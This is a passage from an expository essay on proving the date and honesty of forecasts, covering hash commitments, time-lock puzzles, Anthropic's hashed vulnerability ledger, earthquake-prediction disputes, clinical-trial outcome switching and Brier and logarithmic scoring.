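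Posting the hash on a busy forum may be enough to establish its date, if people trust the forum's operators not to alter the post and some readers keep copies. Newspapers are harder to alter. From 1995 the company Surety printed a weekly hash in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*, covering all the documents its customers had stamped that week. Timestamping authorities can also add the time to a hash and sign the result, without needing to see the text. A corrupt authority could sign a false date, so Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed in 1991 that each certificate should include a hash of earlier ones. The authority then cannot insert a backdated certificate without contradicting certificates that other customers already hold.

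Bitcoin extends this idea to thousands of computers run by strangers. The researcher can put her hash into a transaction, and to change it later she would have to redo the enormous computation behind every block added since. The recorded time may be off by an hour or two, which hardly matters for a forecast about 2028. A sealed, postmarked letter to oneself, a low-tech option suggested in the 2022 forum discussion, is weak evidence because anyone can mail themselves an empty, unsealed envelope and fill it later.

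All these methods show that a text existed by a certain date, but the text may be much older. If the researcher wants to show that 80% was her view in January 2027, and not a figure from an old file, she can include something in the text that nobody could have known earlier, such as that morning's headlines.

### Sealing many forecasts at once

A forecaster can timestamp a thousand predictions at once by combining them into one hash with a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. With four forecasts, she seals each with its own nonce to get the hashes *H*<sub>1</sub> to *H*<sub>4</sub>. She then hashes *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub> together to get *H*<sub>12</sub>, and *H*<sub>3</sub> and *H*<sub>4</sub> together to get *H*<sub>34</sub>. Finally, she hashes *H*<sub>12</sub> and *H*<sub>34</sub> together to get the root, which is all she publishes.

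To open only the third forecast, she reveals its text and nonce along with *H*<sub>4</sub> and *H*<sub>12</sub>. A reader computes *H*<sub>3</sub>, combines it with *H*<sub>4</sub> to get *H*<sub>34</sub>, combines that with *H*<sub>12</sub>, and checks the result against the root. The other three forecasts stay secret. With 1,024 forecasts, opening one requires revealing only ten extra hashes. However, the root does not show how many forecasts it covers, so a forecaster could open only the successes and hide the failures.

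### Making a seal open by itself

A hash does not contain the text, so nobody can recover the forecast from it if the author refuses to release it, forgets or dies. To guarantee publication, the author has to store the text somewhere in a form that becomes readable on the right date.

In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed doing this with a time-lock puzzle. The author encrypts the text and hides the key behind a calculation that takes a long time. She picks two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n*. The calculation is to start with 2, square it, keep the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeat this *T* times, which gives

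2<sup>2<sup>*T*</sup></sup> mod *n*.

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The author knows *p* and *q*, so she can first reduce the huge exponent 2<sup>*T*</sup> to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and then get the answer almost at once.

The difficulty is choosing *T*, which requires forecasting how fast computers will become. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer in Belgium, solved it in April 2019, about 15 years early, after roughly three and a half years of computing on an ordinary desktop. Another group, using specialised hardware, was about to finish after two months. The puzzle could as easily have remained unsolved, because solving it depended on someone caring enough to run a computer for years.

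A threshold scheme relies on a group of people instead of a slow calculation. The best-known example is drand, a network of independent organisations that jointly publish a new random value every few seconds. Each value is also a digital signature on a numbered round, and a set minimum number of members must take part to produce it. An author can encrypt a text so that only the signature for a chosen future round will unlock it. If she wants the text to open on 30 June 2028, she looks up a round due that day, encrypts the text to that round's number and publishes the encrypted file. Once the network signs that round as part of its normal operation, anyone can use the signature to decrypt the file.

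The timing is precise, and no single member can open the file early, though enough members acting together could. If the network shut down in 2027, the file might never open. The method also relies on a type of cryptography that a large quantum computer could break, which matters more for a 20-year forecast than for an 18-month one.

George's service is simpler to use but requires more trust. A user enters a public teaser, the claim and a date to reveal it. The service encrypts the claim and immediately publishes its hash. On the chosen date, it decrypts the claim, checks it against the hash, and publishes the text with the nonce. Users can't delete a sealed claim. George intended this rule to stop people from making many similar claims and removing the failures.

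George acknowledges that he can decrypt claims before their date. Each claim also passes in readable form through his server and a content filter run by OpenAI. This hardly matters for a prediction about an election, but a forecaster who believes her text would help people build a dangerous capability shouldn't send it to a stranger's website and a leading AI developer. She could compute her own hash and paste only that into the service, but then the service couldn't reveal her forecast automatically, which is what makes it useful.

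Automatic opening is risky when the sealed text includes hazardous reasoning. The researcher can't know in January 2027 whether her training method will still be dangerous in June 2028, and she can't withdraw the encrypted file once it is public. Two seals would be safer. The forecast could open automatically on the due date, while the description of her method stays under a plain hash, with a separate nonce, for her to reveal when the method is no longer secret.

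The second seal is worth the trouble because, once she opens it, readers can compare her method with how the winning robot was trained and judge whether her forecast came true for the reasons she gave or by luck. Until she opens it, readers can learn nothing reliable about its contents without a zero-knowledge proof.

### Anthropic's hashes for undisclosed software flaws

The largest use of sealing in AI so far covers discoveries a company says it has already made, but it works the same way as sealing a forecast. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's new model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so describing them would have helped attackers. The researchers recognised that withholding the details made some of their claims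 hard to verify.

Carlini and colleagues therefore published SHA-3 hashes of 15 documents, some of them flaw reports and others working attacks. The targets included web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and a phone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. They noted that the hashes did not prove anything about the files, which "could be empty".

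Unopened hashes can still impress readers. The blog post *Phase Shift* lists them among several signs that gave its author, a non-technical reader, enough confidence to take the findings seriously. That confidence has some basis, because a company that promises to reveal what it hashed by a deadline will be embarrassed if it can't. But on the day of publication, the evidence came from the promise, and the hashes added nothing to it.

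None of the 15 hashes seems to have been publicly matched to its original document. All 15 were still in place on 17 July. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April, the day of the announcement, the deadline would have been 20 August. Some of the flaws may have become public in other ways, but that doesn't verify the hashes, because only the original document will reproduce its hash.

Anthropic has since used hashes on a much larger scale. On 22 May it put a ledger online with a hash for each software flaw it had reported or planned to report, and by 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries (Anthropic, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), 5,087 entries were labelled "disclosed" and 217 were labelled "fixed". "Disclosed" means that Anthropic had told the software's maintainers, while the public could still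 see only the hash and a few facts such as the severity. The 217 "fixed" entries, about 3% of the ledger, are the closest thing to a count of hashes whose underlying text has been published.

One opened entry, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRHVDRQ1 · unicorn* (2026), concerns Unicorn, a program that imitates computer processors. Anthropic dates the seal to 9 April and the opening to 17 August, 13 days after a fix came out. The original text can be downloaded in a strict format, with its fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, so everyone who hashes it should get the same result. It has no nonce, which would be a serious mistake in a one-line forecast. This text would still be very hard to guess because it combines a random-looking identifier, a time to the second and several sentences of technical prose.

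The dates are harder to verify than the hashes. Anthropic states that an entry's "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. The ledger was not yet public on 9 April, so it cannot confirm that date for the Unicorn entry. If an entry's hash and text first went online in the same update, a match between them would not show when Anthropic had the finding. An outsider can rule this out only with a copy of the ledger from before the text was published.

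Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has reviewed the ledger twice. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) counted 27 fixed findings and another ten that were still sealed past Anthropic's 90-day deadline. The ledger had had no real updates in its first three weeks. About three months later, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the ledger had grown to 2,736 entries, of which 202 were fixed and 245 withdrawn. Anthropic had updated it only in bulk, so the reveal dates did not match the days the findings had appeared. The dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, over twice as many as the ledger.

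Garrity suspected careless record-keeping, and nothing in either review suggests that an opened text failed to match its hash. But he didn't report recomputing any of the hashes, and it isn't clear that anyone outside Anthropic has done so on a large scale. For most purposes, a fix issued by the software's maintainers is better evidence that a flaw was real. The hash is needed only to show that Anthropic knew about the flaw by a certain date, and the ledger's records are weakest on this point.

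Another limit is that outsiders can't tell why a sealed finding was withdrawn. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and the date. The finding may have been false or a duplicate, or Anthropic may only have edited the text, which produces a new hash and a new entry. Anthropic promises in *About this dashboard* (2026) never to remove a hash, so outsiders can at least count these withdrawals.

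Seals should now open sooner because Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published on 16 November 2026, cut the company's usual wait before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

### The sealed answers of First Proof

On 5 February 2026, a group of 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own research, under the name First Proof, and invited people to try them on AI systems. They had already solved every question but had never put the solutions online, so no model could have learned them in training. To keep the test fair, they uploaded the answers in encrypted form and scheduled the key for release on 13 February, which gave everyone about a week to try the questions (UNU, 2026).

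*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* reports that the solutions came out on 13 February as planned. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* puts the release early on the 14th. The answers were due just before midnight, so time zones could explain the difference. There is no record of anyone decrypting the original files and comparing them with the published solutions.

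The check would have been worth making, because with some common encryption methods, including the one George's service uses, a skilled cheat can prepare a single file that decrypts to different texts under different keys. George's service avoids this problem by also publishing a hash. The mathematicians had little reason to cheat, since others would have exposed a faulty proof as soon as they read it.

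The seal also couldn't show whether an AI system's answer was right. For a second set of ten questions, the organisers had anonymous specialists grade the work of four AI systems. Nature reported that the results came out on 10 June.

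## Cheating with sealed predictions and the rules that prevent it

Selective revealing means sealing many predictions and opening only the ones that came true. The cheater publishes a separate hash for each prediction and relies on nobody counting the hashes. Unlike the trick with the twelve election winners, this works even when the hash function is secure.

Suppose he wants to look infallible on ten yes-or-no questions about what AI systems will do in 2027. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible sets of answers. He writes out all of them and seals each with its own nonce, which takes a laptop less than a second. One text must be right on every question, so at the end of the year he opens that one and says nothing about the other 1,023. If he can live with one mistake, which might even look more natural, 128 texts are enough. (Error-correcting codes, which engineers use to repair garbled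 messages, show which 128 to pick.)

He could also seal a lot of long shots. If each has a probability *p* of coming true by luck, and the *N* claims are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one claim fails, and (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is the chance that all *N* fail. If a forecaster seals 100 versions of a claim, each with a 1% chance of coming true by luck, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. With 300 versions it is 95%. The chance is even higher if no two versions can both be true, because their individual chances then add up. A hundred such versions at 1% each cover every possibility, so one of them is certain to be right.

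An audience that sees one sealed prediction opened has to guess how many others the forecaster sealed, and that number greatly affects how much a success should raise its trust. Suppose the audience starts by giving her a 10% chance of having a good secret reason, and assumes that anyone with such a reason would certainly be right. If she sealed only one prediction, and it had a 1% chance of coming true by luck, its success raises the 10% to 92%. If she might have sealed 100 versions, the same success raises it only to 15%.

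### Counting the seals

The remedy is a public count of how many predictions each person has sealed. George banned deletion on his service but also considered two softer rules. One would allow deletion for a short time after sealing, and the other would allow it at any time but leave the date and the public teaser on display. The second rule would preserve the count, but readers couldn't tell which of the deleted claims had failed.

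A count of each forecaster's sealed predictions is reliable only if someone checks who owns each account. Otherwise, someone with a hundred accounts can seal one prediction from each and later claim only the account whose prediction came true. A register can prevent this by verifying identities, but that excludes people who want to forecast anonymously, including some of those with the most sensitive knowledge. The count can also reveal information to competitors. If the cooking-robot researcher seals nothing for a year and then six predictions in a week, her rivals will wonder what happened in her laboratory.

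A forecaster can also seal predictions outside the register. To prevent this, she should announce in advance the one place where her seals count, and her audience should ignore any that appear elsewhere.

Readers who know only how many forecasts were sealed can't tell a hundred honest forecasts on different subjects from a hundred versions of one forecast. They also need to know which question each sealed forecast answers.

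### VAN and the tolerances that decided its success

Even a single sealed prediction, opened on time, can mislead if its wording fits many outcomes. If the researcher had sealed "robots will be doing real cooking in ordinary homes by mid-2028", she could open it after almost any progress and say that was what she had meant. George's service asks three AI models to judge each opened claim, and they can return the verdict "partially supported". But that verdict comes after the event, when the author of a vague claim has already benefited from the vagueness.

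Seismologists have long argued about predictions of this kind. In 1981 three physicists at the University of Athens, Panayiotis Varotsos, Kessar Alexopoulos and Kostas Nomicos, reported that weak electric signals in the ground preceded earthquakes in Greece. Their method became known as VAN, after their initials. At first the group sent its predictions to the Greek authorities and selected scientists, eventually including 30 institutes abroad, rather than publishing them. Usually, then, a record showed that a message had existed before the earthquake, and the argument was over what would have counted as a success.

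Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, examined all 32 predictions the group issued between January 1987 and November 1989 and could score 29 of them. The group had used more than one tolerance for distance from the predicted location and more than one for the delay, so Mulargia and Gasperini tried each combination. To count as a match, an earthquake also had to have a magnitude within 0.7 of the prediction.

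| Allowed distance | Allowed delay | Correct predictions, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 11 days | 1 |
| 30 km | 22 days | 4 |
| 120 km | 11 days | 20 |
| 120 km | 22 days | 28 |

So the same messages could be scored as almost all wrong or almost all right. Twenty of the 29 also named two alternative earthquakes, and Mulargia and Gasperini generously accepted either. They still attributed the successes to chance, even when they counted 28, because Greece had 547 earthquakes in the period large enough to match some prediction. They also found that VAN predictions came just after strong earthquakes in the same place more often than chance would explain.

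The two sides argued in the letters pages of *Physics Today* in June 1998. In *Claims of Success in Using Geoelectrical Precursors to Predict Earthquakes Are Criticized*, Stavrakakis, Geller and colleagues (1998) complained that the group kept extending the time limit on its predictions. In 1981 the group had described signals that came a few minutes or about seven hours before an earthquake. By 1984 the interval was 6 to 115 hours, and later it was one or two months. The critics also disputed the group's claim to have predicted 10 of the 14 Greek earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more between January 1987 and June 1995. It had issued 63 predictions in those eight and a half years, naming 94 earthquakes in all. At two months each, 63 predictions laid end to end would cover ten and a half years. The critics added that the group should have ended an alarm once a small earthquake fitted the prediction,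 but that it kept the alarm open and claimed any larger earthquake that followed.

Varotsos and two colleagues replied that their predictions did have tolerances: 0.7 in magnitude, about 100 km in distance and up to several weeks in time. They objected that a guesser whose predictions covered every date would still have to name the right place, which would take about 30 guesses in a region 1,000 km square. They also thought the rule about small earthquakes was unfair, because it would disqualify a correct warning of a magnitude 7 earthquake if a few tremors came first. This objection is reasonable where the message stated a magnitude, but according to the critics, some messages did not, and almost none gave a clear expiry date.

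Statistical tests have not settled whether the VAN group's predictions beat chance. *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog* found that 67.9% of the predictions succeeded within 22 days, against an average of 37.2% for random draws from past earthquakes. In *VAN earthquake predictions*, Kagan (1996) applied rules that the group had newly spelled out and found that seven earthquakes matched the predictions, when about three were expected by chance. The probability of doing that well by chance was 3.6%. But the group had written those rules after seeing the data, and the rules had at least six adjustable parts. With a different earthquake catalogue, the probability rose to at least 10%. After Kagan removed aftershocks, it was either 3.3% or 35%, depending on how he identified them. He also got seven successes without electrical measurements, using a simple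 rule that raised an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more.

Time-stamping every VAN message would not have resolved this disagreement, because it is about distances, delays and catalogues that the group could have specified in one paragraph in 1987.

### M8 and the rules fixed in 1992

The M8 test began with a long report of this kind. M8 is a computer program from Moscow that counts small and moderate earthquakes inside large circles and raises an alarm, usually lasting five years, when activity is unusually high. It had apparently predicted the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, but many American seismologists thought this was luck because the circle was so large and the alarm so long.

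*A test to evaluate the earthquake prediction algorithm, M8* (Healy, Kossobokov and Dewey, 1992) set out four rules meant to exclude "cheating or self deception". The method had to be fully documented and open to anyone. It had to run on widely available computers. Its adjustable settings and data source had to be fixed before the earthquakes happened. The testers had to state in advance what random guessing would achieve and how they would compare the method with it. The test covered earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more in 147 circles, each 427 km in radius. The first list put 38 of these circles on alert.

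The design still had weaknesses. The test officially started on 1 July 1991, but colleagues did not receive the first list until 19 September, so nobody outside the team could vouch for the list during the first eleven weeks. The delay did no harm, because no earthquake large enough to count had occurred by the following May. The team also changed a rule after looking at old data. The program had caught six of the ten earthquakes from 1985 to 1991. Two of the four it missed had struck a circle where an earlier earthquake had already ended the alarm, so the program caught eight if the alarm continued after the first earthquake. Healy and colleagues decided to run both versions in future, and acknowledged that they could not properly estimate the significance of the second version's score on the same data that had suggested the change.

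Their caution was justified. *Testing an earthquake prediction algorithm* (Kossobokov, Healy and Dewey, 1997) reports that the revised rule caught eight out of ten past earthquakes, which random alarms would have matched in only 2.87% of trials. In the first four years of real prediction, the program caught five out of nine, which random alarms would have matched in 53% of trials, so it did about as well as guessing. If the team had been free to adjust the rules again in 1995, this result might never have appeared.

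The M8 algorithm did better in a parallel test on larger earthquakes. *Testing earthquake prediction algorithms* (Kossobokov, Romashkova and colleagues, 1999) reported that five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more struck the test area between 1992 and 1997, and that M8 had predicted all five. The alarms covered 36% of the available space and time, weighted by where earthquakes usually occur, so the chance of predicting all five by luck was 0.36<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.6%. For earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 and above, M8 predicted 10 out of 19 with alarms covering 40%, and the chance of doing at least that well by luck was about one in five.

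The perfect score did not last. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, counted 10 successes out of 18 for the larger earthquakes between 1992 and 2009. They estimated a 3.7% probability of doing that well by chance, or up to 6.4% after allowing for uncertainty about where large earthquakes occur. One more success would have lowered the 6.4% to 3.8%, and one more failure would have raised it to 9.4%.

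The total of 18 is open to dispute for two reasons. First, the original rules set a minimum magnitude but no maximum. After the Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, analysts argued that it was outside the range M8 was built for, and Molchan and Romashkova left it out, preferring an upper limit of 8.5. A limit of 8.7 would have added one success and two failures, making 11 out of 21. Second, seismologists revise magnitudes. The M8 website counted a 1995 earthquake off the Kuril island of Iturup as a success because its listed magnitude was 8.0 until 1997, but later catalogues give 7.9, which is too small to count.

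According to Kossobokov's *Predictability of Great Earthquakes* (2015), the predictions still went to a limited audience of about 150 observers every January and July. Kossobokov put confidence in the method above 99%, a much stronger claim than Molchan and Romashkova's figures support. He noted that the magnitude 7.9 earthquake in Nepal that April fell outside the test area for magnitude 7.5 and above, but that a modified version of M8 would have predicted it. That may be true, but fixed rules protect an audience even from sincere forecasters, and Nepal could not count as a success because the modification wasn't part of the test.

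M8 is a modest success at best, and its circles are too wide for most practical use. But its critics and supporters can at least calculate how much each disputed earthquake matters. An AI forecaster should expect similar trouble from revised data. If her criteria refer to a benchmark score, she should specify which version of the benchmark counts and the date for reading the score, since the benchmark's maintainers may later correct the answers.

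### Hiding only the probability

The earthquake disputes suggest sealing as little as possible. The researcher could publish her question and its criteria in full and seal only the number 80. Anybody could then point out in January 2027 that "home kitchen" is ambiguous, while there is still time to fix it. She could not choose the criteria after the test, and readers would notice if she sealed two different probabilities for the same question. She would need the nonce, because without it a rival could discover the sealed number by hashing every whole number from 0 to 100.

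The drawback is that her rivals can learn from the question what she is thinking about. This may be acceptable for a forecast about household robots, since plenty of people are already thinking about them. If the dangerous part is the idea that a certain capability is possible at all, she cannot publish the question either.

She can sometimes hide which question interests her by forecasting many at once. Suppose another organisation has published a list of 50 questions about AI, including the one about the cooking robot. If she seals a probability for every question, nobody can tell which forecast has a secret reason behind it. This takes much more work, and she may have only the common view to offer on the other 49. The list must also already include her question, because asking the organisation to add it would reveal her interest.

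### What happened when clinical trials registered their outcomes

Public criteria help only if somebody later compares them with the result the forecaster announces. The best evidence on how often people make this comparison comes from medicine. Before a clinical trial begins, its researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as patients' blood pressure after six months, in a public database that records the date. This is meant to stop them from measuring twenty outcomes and reporting only the three that favoured the drug, which is a form of selective revealing.

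*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. It compared each article with the plan from before the trial began and accepted any change that the article declared. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials called for a correction.

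The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online, and the *BMJ* formally corrected one trial. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to declare such changes, but the *New England Journal* said it had never required authors to comply.

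Some of the editors' objections had merit. The *Annals* editors wrote that planning outcomes in advance matters but "is not an altar at which to worship", since a plan can be wrong. They also considered registry entries vague and often out of date compared with a trial's full protocol. But COMPare allowed changes if the authors declared them, and it relied on the registry only when it could find no pre-trial protocol. Only 29 of the 67 trials had made such a protocol public. *JAMA* suggested that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare the documents, a task that took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial.

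An undeclared change may be honest. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined the effect of switching outcomes, and the switches favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials. COMPare also covered only five journals over six weeks, but larger samples confirm that the problem is common. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, almost all of them medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a main outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary one. Many of the articles did not report whether the changes had been disclosed. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a review of gastroenterology trials, found a major discrepancy in a main outcome in 76 of 285 trials. The most common kind, found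 in 32 of the 76, was a change in when the researchers took the measurement, which in a forecast would amount to moving the deadline.

Reminding people to check may not be enough. In one trial, peer reviewers received information about each study's registration, but this had no detectable effect on discrepancies, according to the 2023 review.

Sealed forecasts are better protected in one way, because altered text no longer matches the hash. But a forecaster can still announce "my sealed prediction came true" and count on nobody reading the criteria. Medical journals have professional editors, a published standard and a public register, and they still missed most of the discrepancies. A forecaster with none of these should name somebody in advance who will compare the criteria with the outcome and publish the result, preferably on the same page as the original hash. This may take a few hours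 per forecast, and somebody has to pay for that time.

### Predictions that stay shut

A forecaster whose prediction has failed can leave it sealed. If she seals ten predictions, she can open only the ones that came true and appear to have a perfect record, whether she got eight right or five. Automatic opening prevents this, but she may think it too risky.

The easiest remedy is a convention that any prediction still sealed after its due date counts as failed. It works only if the audience knows that the prediction exists, which is another reason to count sealed predictions. The convention is also harsh on a forecaster who has fallen ill or lost the nonce needed to open the seal.

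The penalty for leaving a prediction sealed can be a lost deposit. The forecaster hands over, say, $1,000 with each hash and gets it back when she opens the seal, whether or not the prediction came true. An honest forecaster loses only the use of the money in the meantime. The cheat with 1,024 sets of answers would have to deposit $1,024,000, and if he opened only the correct one he would forfeit $1,023,000. A program on a blockchain can hold the money and check the hash automatically, so the forecaster doesn't have to trust anyone with the deposit.

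The deposit is hard to set because it has to exceed what a forecaster gains by hiding a failure, and that gain varies enormously. A company raising $50 million on one impressive forecast would gladly lose $99,000 in deposits on 99 failed ones. A deposit large enough to deter the company would keep out a graduate student who may know just as much. Long forecasts make this worse, because tying up $1,000 until 2039 is a real expense. The audience also has to disregard sealed predictions without a deposit, or a cheat will use those for long shots.

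A deposit also puts pressure on people to publish things they shouldn't. If the researcher comes to believe that her text has become more dangerous since she sealed it, she will lose the deposit if she keeps the text secret, and her refusal to publish will look the same as a cheat's.

### Texts that are still dangerous on the opening date

Sealing the reasoning separately from the forecast avoids some of this trouble, but sometimes the forecast itself is dangerous to reveal. A prediction that AI systems will be able to break into a particular kind of network by a given month may still help attackers when that month arrives if nobody has fixed the weakness.

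She can then open the seal to one person, giving them the text and the nonce. That person recomputes the hash, applies the criteria and announces whether the prediction came true. They should also announce whether the text made a single clear prediction, because a document containing several incompatible predictions would also match its hash. Everyone else learns the result without seeing the text, and the forecaster sets a new date for publishing it.

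When a forecaster publishes the hash of a sealed prediction, she should name the person who will judge it if the text is too dangerous to reveal. If she waited until the due date, she could approach several people and use the one who interpreted her criteria most favorably. The judge should report the result even if it embarrasses her, because a forecaster whose prediction has failed has an obvious motive to say that the text is too dangerous to reveal.

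This arrangement loses much of the seal's appeal. Anyone can check a hash, but only one person has read the text, and everyone else must trust that person's competence and honesty. The text may also leak. In January 1998 a Greek newspaper filled its front page with a "confidential message" in which the VAN group had warned the Ministry of Public Works of a magnitude 6 earthquake. Stavros Anagnostopoulos, a former chairman of Greece's earthquake protection agency, wrote that no earthquake followed, and that the experts the authorities asked to assess the warning had too little information to do so.

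## Track records under scoring rules

A forecaster whose probabilities are safe to publish does not need seals or judges. She can post each probability with its date and resolution criteria and keep her reasoning private. As the questions resolve, anyone can calculate how accurate she has been.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the cooking-robot researcher says 80% and the robot passes its test, she scores (0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.04. If it fails, she scores 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Some authors add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so published scores can be compared directly only if they use the same convention.

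The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. The researcher's 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the robot passes and −1.61 if it fails. The logarithmic score differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, recalls that this happened to players in his mathematics department's football tournaments who gambled everything on the last few matches.

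Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose she believes the probability is *p* and states *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and she scores (1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>. Otherwise she scores *q*<sup>2</sup>. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)*q*<sup>2</sup> = (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*(1 − *p*).

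The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If she believes 40% and says 80%, her expected score is 0.16 worse than if she had said 40%.

If the rule used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, it would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believed an event was 80% likely would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for saying 100%.

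The proof assumes that she wants only the best expected score. MacKay points out that with a prize for the winner, or a bonus for passing some threshold, honest forecasts may no longer be the best strategy, because a player in second place does better by giving more extreme probabilities than she believes. He admits that when he was leading the 2010 tournament with a few games left, he gave more cautious probabilities than he believed, to protect his lead. An expected loss of 0.16 on one question will also hardly deter a researcher from forecasting 80% if that forecast would bring in an investor.

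### Calibration and discrimination

An average score reflects two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. She discriminates well if she gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to those that don't.

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 events, half of which happen. Ann says 50% for every event. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. Ben says 90% for 50 events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which five happen. He is equally well calibrated, and his forecasts also discriminate between likely and unlikely events. Cara sorts the events as Ben does but says 70% and 30%, because she underestimates how much she knows. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 for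 Ann, 0.09 for Ben and 0.13 for Cara.

To separate the two abilities, group the questions by the probability the forecaster gave. Then

average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

If a fraction *f* of all the events happened, the uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), which is the score of someone who states *f* every time. Discrimination is the average squared difference between *f* and the fraction that happened in each group. Miscalibration is the same average with each group's stated probability in place of *f*. Cara's score is 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.13. *Calibration in Context* (2026) gives a similar split for any proper score.

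In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) applied this method to 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit had made over about six years. The average Brier score was 0.074, made up of 0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for miscalibration. Like Cara, the analysts were underconfident. A simple formula that pushed every probability towards 0 or 1 cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes tuned the formula on the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones.

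Readers can correct for poor calibration once they have seen enough of a forecaster's record. If Cara's 70% forecasts come true 90% of the time, they can read her next 70% as 90%. They can't make up for a lack of discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Good secret reasons should improve discrimination, so discrimination is stronger evidence of them than calibration, which a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can provably achieve.

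### How long a record has to be

Suppose the events in question each have an 80% chance of happening, the researcher says 80% every time, and a rival always says 50%. When an event happens, she scores 0.04 and he scores 0.25, so she gains 0.21 on him. When it doesn't, she scores 0.64 and loses 0.39. Her average gain per question is

0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.09,

with a standard deviation of 0.24. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of her average gain is 0.24/√*n*. After about 28 questions, her expected lead is two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

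A better-informed rival is much harder to shake off. If he says 70%, she gains 0.05 when an event happens and loses 0.15 when it doesn't. Her average gain is now only 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and she needs about 256 questions. In general, if her probability *p* is correct and the rival is off by *d*, the number is

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*<sup>2</sup>,

so halving the gap between the forecasters quadruples the length of the record.

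With that many questions, her expected lead is two standard errors, so bad luck will leave her short of that threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching it, she needs roughly twice as many questions, about 57 against the first rival and 516 against the second.

MacKay won the 2010 tournament, which covered 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002 over a colleague who had been copying the bookmakers' odds. Using similar arithmetic, he reckoned that a winner needs a margin of more than 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

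Larger tournaments on world events suggest that skill persists, though imperfectly. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that forecasters' rankings in one season of the Good Judgment Project, a multi-year geopolitical forecasting study, correlated at 0.37 and 0.44 with their rankings in the next. Each season had more than 100 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. A single AI researcher who must keep her reasoning secret can't offer her audience comparable evidence of skill.

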